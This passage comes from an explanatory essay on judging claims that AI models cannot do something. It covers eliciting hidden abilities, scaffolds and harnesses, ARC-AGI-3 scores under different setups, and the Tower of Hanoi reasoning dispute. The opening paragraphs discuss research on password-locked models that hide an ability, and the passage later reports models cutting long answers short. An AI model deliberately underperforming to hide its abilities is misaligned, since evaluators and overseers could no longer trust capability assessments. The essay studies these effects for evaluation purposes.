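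They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs someone to recognise good answers but not to write them. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions and the researchers trained it on the best 64, repeating this 50 times. The training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one so bad at the subject that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning failed completely.

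Models that hide an ability behind a password may be easier to unlock than real models that hide one for other reasons. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made models harder to unlock with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is absent. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it. They recommend fine-tuning where possible and found that combining methods can help.

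A failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations is therefore much stronger evidence of inability than a failure after prompting alone. It is still only weak evidence that the model would fail with tools or a different scaffold, which these experiments did not test.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

Success after fine-tuning does not prove that a model already had an ability, because the model may have learned it during the training. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude prompts that effectively supply the ability, such as one containing a dictionary in a test of translating words. Training data can supply the ability in the same way.

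The amount of training needed is one clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs. For each training example i, let ℓ_i be the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. A confident correct prediction needs few bits. If there are n examples, and the finished model needs L bits on average for new ones, the excess description length is

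EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ... + ℓ_n) − n × L

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits. The first improves abruptly after ten examples, so its total loss is 109 bits and its EDL is 9. The second improves steadily, so its total loss is about 550 bits and its EDL about 450. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model absorbed about 50 times as much information, so the first is more likely to have had the ability already.

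*Bits That Count* reports that revealing an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it one to a similar level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Another criterion is how many of the model's parameters, or adjustable values, the training has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

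The same small amount of training can have very different effects on different models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on only 29 examples of written reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions improved little or got worse. A natural reading is that the large model already had most of the ability it needed.

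None of these measures sharply separates what a model already knew from what the training taught it. A simple new rule may take very little information to teach, so a small EDL doesn't prove that the model knew the rule beforehand. The result also depends on the training method. Early in training, a model may improve just by learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat separately from learning the task.

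For some inability claims, the amount of data needed to make the model succeed matters more than whether that data reveals an ability or teaches it. If anyone can download a model's weights and 29 examples are enough to make it succeed, a claim that it can't help an attacker is unsafe. The claim may still hold against attackers who can't obtain a large, expensive dataset if success requires one.

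## Tools and the software around the model

No prompt can show a model whether the program it has just written works, so other software has to run the program and send back the result. Such software can prevent failures that no rewording of the prompt or retry would fix. It can also do so much of the task that a success is weak evidence of the model's own ability.

### What a scaffold does

Many researchers call the scaffold a harness. To see what it adds, take one of the 20 faulty programs from the invented test, in which the model could not execute code. With a scaffold, a repair might go like this:

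1. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools.
2. The model asks for a file, and the scaffold adds its text to the context.
3. The model writes a repair and asks to run it. The scaffold runs it and returns an error message.
4. The model corrects the repair and runs it again.
5. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold asks the model for a summary and continues from that.
6. A test program or a second copy of the model checks the result. If the repair keeps failing, the scaffold restores the original file and starts again.

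Each part deals with a different kind of failure.

| Part of the scaffold | Failure it can remove |
|---|---|
| Running code | Slips in long calculations that the model would otherwise do in text |
| Returning errors | Mistakes that the model could fix if it saw them |
| Storing notes | Forgetting earlier findings when the context fills up |
| Splitting the task | Losing track of a job too large for one context |
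| Checking drafts | Submitting a first draft with a fixable error |
| Restarting | Continuing from a mistake that has ruined the attempt |

Checking a model's drafts can raise or lower its success rate. Suppose 40% of the drafts are right, and revision fixes half of the wrong drafts it receives but spoils half of the right ones. A checker that sends 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones for revision raises the success rate to 62%. One that sends 20% of wrong drafts and 50% of right ones lowers it to 36%.

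*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects on TerminalBench. Models revised their own work several times without seeing any test results. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 69.9% to 73.0%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 73.0%.

### One model, several scores

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports GPT-4's scores with two different scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, the set of real software bugs mentioned earlier. GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant files and put them in the prompt, and 28.3% with CodeR, which divided the work among several agents. These were leaderboard entries from different teams, so the scaffold may not have been the only difference.

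Newer models need less elaborate software around them for this kind of task. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that an agent written in 100 lines of Python scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Memorised solutions may account for part of such scores, since OpenAI warned in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. Epoch AI, a research group, still considers the scaffold (the software around the model) as important to performance on this benchmark as the model's raw capabilities.

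The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad provides a case without outside tools. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal, even though the model generated 32 answers to each problem and picked one.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a loop. The model wrote a solution and tried to improve it, then looked for errors under a different prompt and corrected them. The loop accepted a solution only after it had passed repeated checks. This solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved five in the same loop. Inference compute was not matched between this setup and the one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of a medal, so the comparison can't separate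 the benefit of checking from the benefit of more computation. It does show that the claim "Gemini 2.5 Pro can't reach a medal standard" depended on the setup.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of forgetting

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Each level's score is the square of the ratio of the human baseline action count to the model's, up to a cap, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that no frontier model scored above 0.5% on the games that ARC Prize keeps back for testing.

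OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and attributes part of the model's difficulty to the official test software, which caused forgetting in two ways. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

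*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested the same model on the same games inside Codex, OpenAI's current coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name). Codex could write and run programs and keep files.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official software | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, old context summarised | 38.3% |
| General coding agent | 89.6% |
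| The same agent, told to stop and report difficulties | 91.0% |
| The same, with a script handling restarts | 93.3% |
| Agent built for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

OpenAI's setups differed from Rodionov's in other ways too. For example, Rodionov's agents received a general description of levels and restarts, and pictures of the games as well as text. The rise from 38.3% to 89.6% therefore can't be credited to code and files alone. But most of the gap between 13.3% and 97.9% closed before anyone added software designed for these games.

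ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in two ways. Its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising old context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games held back from the public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
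|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard setup but very little in the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less at every level of effort, so a larger budget can't explain their advantage.

Scores still differed between the two setups in November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with the adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

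Comparisons between models are misleading when the setups differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from different setups. On the standard one, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The newer model also made a large difference. With much the same memory features as Astra had when it scored 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, which are easier. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far.

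### A claim that names its resources

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a well-known inability claim, Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) did specify the setup. They argued that language models cannot plan or check their own plans "by themselves". They proposed a loop in which the model suggests a plan, an external program checks it against the rules, and the model revises it in response to any errors. The checker guarantees that any accepted plan is valid. The model also helps translate the problem into a form the checker can use.

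Their evidence included results on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles. With a checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the problems. When researchers disguised the same puzzles by renaming the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%, even with the checker, which could reject bad plans but couldn't make the model propose good ones.

Newer models have weakened the part of the claim about models on their own. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems without a checker and 52.8% of the disguised ones. They put o1 in a separate class, "large reasoning models", so their original claim about language models could still hold for the older class. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025)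 found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a conventional planning program, but that its performance still fell when they disguised the tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test that combines planning with exploration and learning. In the adapted setup, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The games return feedback after each action, but no external program checks the model's plans in advance. The claim that language models can't plan by themselves is now false for the best models on tasks of this size, but an external checker is still useful when a user needs a guarantee.

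### Sorting the gains

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides improvements that don't come from a better base model into three main types.

Inference gain comes from more inference compute, such as longer reasoning or more attempts. In one cited example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own candidate answers. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and training for a narrow use. The main example cited is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from resources that the model's developers and testers don't have, such as classified data, undisclosed vulnerabilities or specialised hardware.

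These types of gain often occur together. In the Olympiad case, the checking loop was a systems gain, and the extra computation it used was an inference gain. Asset gain is a particular problem for inability claims because evaluators can't measure the effect of data they aren't allowed to see. They can at most state that the claim excludes it.

Davidson and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a common unit for such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

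compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model with the enhancement, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without it. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with five times the compute scores 55% without the scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Goemans and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase.

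How much training a tool can replace depends on the task. A calculator may replace an enormous amount of training on long multiplication but none on poetry. For some tasks, such as reporting today's share price, no amount of training can replace a tool.

Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still limits what a scaffold can achieve, and that many of the most impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that cheap enhancements still increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous level of performance.

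### Whose ability is it?

An accountant who uses a spreadsheet is still considered able to prepare accounts. Choosing a tool, giving it the right input and noticing when the output is wrong are part of the skill. Some models also make their own tools. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote maze solvers, simulations of moving guards and programs to check its predictions. A user who needs a maze solved has no reason to disregard a solution because the model wrote code to find it.

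The case against crediting the model is strongest when a person has put the solution into the software. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. A scaffold can also contain strategies that its designer worked out in advance for a whole type of game. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a score achieved with such a scaffold partly measures the designer's intelligence, and that a generally intelligent system wouldn't need help made for each new task.

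Tools also complicate comparisons with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. If a model that uses both does better at the games than they did, that doesn't show how it compares with a person who has the same tools.

Removing tools and memory does not necessarily make a test neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a setup that deletes this reasoning handicaps them in a way that OpenAI's products don't. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup, which has no provider-specific settings, as a way to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard setup and an adapted one. The standard score is more useful for comparing how models perform with the same minimal interface, and the adapted score for estimating what a customer could achieve.

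The boundary between a model and the software around it also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that written reasoning began as a technique outside researchers applied to models, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The paper expects the most general ideas from scaffolds to follow the same path. It also acknowledges that a commercial model may already use tools that the tester cannot see. "Without tools" may therefore mean only that the tester supplied none.

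How much credit a model deserves for succeeding with tools seems to depend more on who supplied the task-specific knowledge than on how many tools it had. If the model writes a maze solver after exploring the maze, the solver is evidence of the model's ability, but if the designer wrote the solver after seeing the maze, the same success is mostly evidence of the designer's ability. In both cases, it is false to claim that the whole system can't solve the maze.

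### Testing for the designer's knowledge

An evaluator can freeze the scaffold and run it on tasks that its designer has never seen. Wang and colleagues had a model automatically revise a scaffold using 45 TerminalBench tasks, chose the best version using ten more, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The revisions did not improve the average score on those 34 tasks, which was 63.2% across three models with either scaffold.

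Results on new tasks can also be mixed. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of its games, then tried them on the others. On a variant of one game outside the original three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one. On another game outside the three, it scored 0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that success with engineered scaffolds doesn't carry over to unseen games, but the 97.1% was itself a success on an unseen game. The scaffold seems to have contained knowledge that suited some games and not others.

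Rodionov instructed the model to stop and report difficulties. When it stopped, a script only reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, but it also raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a different set of maze puzzles. On TerminalBench, its effects were small and mixed.

Removing one part at a time can show what a scaffold contributes. Rodionov's specialised agent for ARC-AGI-3 organised the model's records and took over the decision to restart a lost game, but it contained no extra rules or solutions. The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart, but the models didn't always use that information well. Handing the decision to a script closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the two agents. The specialised agent also used more computation, about four and a half times as much for GPT-5.5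 at high effort, which may explain some of its advantage.

A scaffold should also be compared with a simpler use of the same budget. Wang and colleagues found that five independent attempts, with unit tests to pick out a correct answer, solved 82.0% of TerminalBench tasks on average. Five rounds of scaffold revision solved 79.0%, counting a task as solved if any round succeeded. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed scaffold and 77.5% when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during play, under the same limit of 2,000 actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that TerminalBench tasks need little beyond a command line, while adaptation helps in unfamiliar games.

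Another check is to run the scaffold with a weaker model. Suppose a strong model scores 20% alone and 80% with a scaffold, and a weak model scores 5% alone. If the weak model also reaches about 80% with the scaffold, the scaffold probably accounts for most of that score. A scaffold that replays human moves is the extreme case, since it would produce the same score with any model or none.

A low score from the weaker model is harder to interpret, because that model may be unable to operate the scaffold. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in a simple loop without memory but only 18 in a more complex scaffold. GLM, a stronger model, solved 98% of the puzzles it met while writing programs and notes, but these did not measurably help Qwen with new puzzles. After further training inside the scaffold, Qwen solved 47 to 52. Some of its earlier failures had come from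 not knowing how to use the scaffold.

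## The Tower of Hanoi dispute worked through

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. The team suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newspapers soon reported the claim, and critics replied that the test was at fault.

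### What the models had to do

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves.

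Shojaee and colleagues used three other puzzles as well.

| Puzzle | Task | Size at which accuracy had collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents without leaving an actor among rival agents | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
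| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 30 blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. It analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. No model could run code, so each had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move meant failure.

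The reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning grew longer with puzzle size at first, then unexpectedly shrank as accuracy neared zero, although most runs were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were failing to use computation available to them.

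### Did the answers fit within the limit?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the longest answers could not fit within the models' token limits. One move, written as three numbers in brackets, takes about 10 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
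| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | 164 times the limit |

The limit therefore made success impossible with 13 or more disks, so we can't learn anything about the model from a score of zero at those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern and removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks in a revised version of their paper.

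But the collapse began at about 8 disks, where the answer takes up only 4% of the limit. The chain of thought counts toward the same limit, and models were instructed to write the complete list of moves for each solution they considered. Even so, the limit left room for 25 complete lists at 8 disks and six at 10. At 12 disks it left room for only one, so it could have contributed to failures there.

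Lawsen's comment originally tried to explain the earlier collapse. If a model rewrote the whole list after every move, the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves, and the budget would run out at about 7 disks. Readers pointed out that the models did not do this, and Lawsen withdrew the calculation. In the revised comment, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit.

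Shojaee and colleagues also looked at where the first wrong move occurred. With 8 disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023. The first 100 moves take up about 1,000 tokens of the answer, so the model had not run out of space when it made the mistake.

### Did the models give up?

Lawsen's remaining explanation is that the models chose not to write such long lists. In one transcript from someone else's replication, a model cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". A critic who reran the test found that with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would call the task too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm and then write a wrong answer without working through the problem.

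This behaviour would explain why the reasoning became shorter. It would also produce mistakes early in the list, so the position of the first error does not rule it out. On Harding and Sharadin's account of ability, such an answer might not count as an attempt, but it would still be a failure for a user who needed the list.

One way to test the explanation is to ask for fewer moves at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and then continued from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, although it never had to write a long list. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, with difficulties starting at 4 disks. The copies mostly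 made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that output length was not the whole explanation, but their experiment does not show that larger puzzles are harder to understand. Dividing the list of moves into short pieces leaves the total number of moves unchanged, and their procedure did not correct mistakes in one piece before starting the next.

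### Puzzles with no solution

The River Crossing test had a more serious fault. The boat held three people in all puzzles with more than three pairs, which made the puzzles with six or more pairs unsolvable. Lawsen pointed out that the program marked models as failing for not solving these impossible puzzles.

In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied that their conclusion did not depend on the larger puzzles, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by move 4.

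This is the best evidence on Apple's side, because the models were apparently failing to find a plan. An 11-move answer is far too short for the token limit to matter, and a model is unlikely to abandon it because of its length. Occasional slips can't explain the result either, since a model that got each move right 90% of the time would get all 11 right in 31% of attempts.

But not all reasoning models failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind used in the 11-move puzzle. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, which has very few solutions.

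The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and repeating this brings everyone over in 197 crossings. The result still shows that a model can produce a long correct answer when the pattern is simple, and that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

Lawsen raised a similar problem with Blocks World. The original prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the scoring program accepted any valid solution. The prompt in the revised paper no longer requires the shortest solution.

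### Following a supplied algorithm

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They inferred that the models had trouble both finding a solution and executing logical steps.

Critics replied that models already know this famous algorithm, so supplying it adds nothing. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. However, the instructions they supplied for that puzzle describe a search, in which the model has to try each possible move, follow it and go back if it leads to a dead end. Because this leaves the model a lot of work, the result is weak evidence about its ability to follow a fixed list of steps.

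Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a stricter version of the Tower of Hanoi task. They used 10 disks with randomly shuffled labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and supplied a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves the models had to write grew, even though they no longer had to work out a strategy. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors that accumulate.

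### How small errors compound

The rule for repeated attempts also applies to moves. If each move is right with probability p and errors are independent, a model gets all T moves right with probability p^T. Even a very reliable model therefore soon fails as the number of disks grows.

| Disks | Moves | Success if each move is 99% reliable | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
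| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1's results show how this could look like a sudden loss of ability. It solved 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks and none with 9. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to 99.3% reliability per move. At the same reliability, the model would solve the 9-disk puzzle about 3% of the time and have about a 43% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row. The zero at 9 disks is therefore unsurprising even if the model reasoned the same way at both sizes.

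Shojaee and colleagues considered a related objection, that the random choice of tokens causes the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which removes that randomness, and the model collapsed slightly earlier, at 8 disks. This is good evidence against random sampling as the main cause. It doesn't rule out compounding errors, because a model can give the highest score to a wrong token, which temperature 0 would then select every time.

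A constant, independent chance of error on each move does not fit all the data, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error with 8 disks after roughly 50 moves, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate it would solve the 5-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, but it solved it nearly every time. It also made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Its reliability per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle, perhaps because it put less work into puzzles that looked too long.

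Raju and Netrapalli also found that the simple formula fitted their results badly. In their theory, a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one, gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. These small errors are related to one another and build up over a long text until they push the model to a wrong token. The resulting formula has two adjustable values: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of directions in which errors can push the output. When q is 2, it simplifies to

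accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accumulated noise can therefore produce a steeper drop than independent errors, without any change in the model's method.

The formula fitted the Tower of Hanoi results and most of the seven other tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It started to fit when they made the model follow a fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Shojaee and colleagues may therefore be right that models reason inconsistently on some tasks.

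### A million moves without an error

If models fail because their errors compound, correcting errors along the way should prevent the failures. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and did not give it a code interpreter.

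MAKER makes a separate set of calls to the model for every move:

1. The software gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model writes one move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards the answer if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers are often confused ones.
4. The software collects more answers until one has k more votes than any other.
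5. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next set of calls.

To see why voting works so well, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. For any order of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

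P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 970,000, but the chance of getting a million moves all right is still only 34%. With a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, and the whole solution succeeds 99% of the time.

GPT-4.1 mini's actual error rate was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. The run took more than three million calls and finished with no wrong moves.

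The calculation assumes that a model's errors on the same move are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, the model got no move wrong in both of two separate runs. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread the position. Discarding long and badly formatted answers lowered the average error rate only slightly, but it also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which mattered more.

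Meyerson and colleagues also measured how often models made mistakes on single moves and found that the rate stayed very stable as the number of disks grew. Individual moves were therefore not much harder in larger puzzles. This makes it less likely that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at 8 disks in the stepwise experiment because the positions had become too complex, although the two experiments used different models and prompts.

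MAKER's designers divided the task into single moves, wrote the software that carried the position from one move to the next, and set the rules for discarding answers and counting votes. They also supplied the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This is much easier to follow than the algorithm in Apple's prompt, which requires a model to keep track of many unfinished subtasks. Meyerson and colleagues say that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, but the run tested only whether a model could follow it.

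The success therefore owes much to the scaffold. It refutes the broader claim that language models can't work through long Tower of Hanoi puzzles without running code, but it doesn't contradict Apple's measurements of single long answers.

### Should the test have allowed code?

Lawsen instead asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 answered with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen concludes that the models understood the solution and had trouble only with writing it all out.

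This changes the task as well as the format, because writing the program takes knowledge of the algorithm, which a model may have memorised, while writing the list takes thousands of accurate steps. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test the model on those steps. They compare it with a student in a mathematics exam. Software could do the integration, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands it. They also doubt that a model that can't reliably follow steps in text could use tools reliably on harder problems.

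The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the test on other grounds in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. He notes that an AI program solved the puzzle in 1957, and argues that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. To the objection that many people also fail with 8 disks, he replies that people fail for lack of memory, which does not excuse failure by a computer with gigabytes of it. He also warns that success on small puzzles can persuade users that a model has a general solution when it does not.

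That warning is sound, and the results support it for anyone who plans to rely on one long, unchecked answer. Marcus's argument about general intelligence depends more on whether tools count as part of the system. A model that may write and run a program can be as reliable as a conventional computer on this puzzle. Without that option, the test measures how well a neural network imitates such a computer in text. Restricting tools is justified in a study of that skill, but the result is then little evidence of what people can achieve with the model.

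### Results from 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that truly followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests shallow pattern matching. Their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi weakens this argument. It models the chance of solving the puzzle as p^T, where p is the reliability per move and T is the number of moves. At a constant 99.9% reliability, that chance falls from 77% with 8 disks to 2% with 12. The drop looks abrupt because the horizontal axis shows the number of disks, and each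 added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

For the same reason, a newer model can be much better than its predecessor and still collapse. Cutting the error rate per move tenfold lets a model complete a list about ten times as long, but that adds only three disks.

Newer models do well on some related puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved block-stacking problems, even when they were disguised. Its reasoning grew by a constant number of tokens per step, so at least in those tests, the model kept working as the problems got longer.

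### A version of the claim that is true

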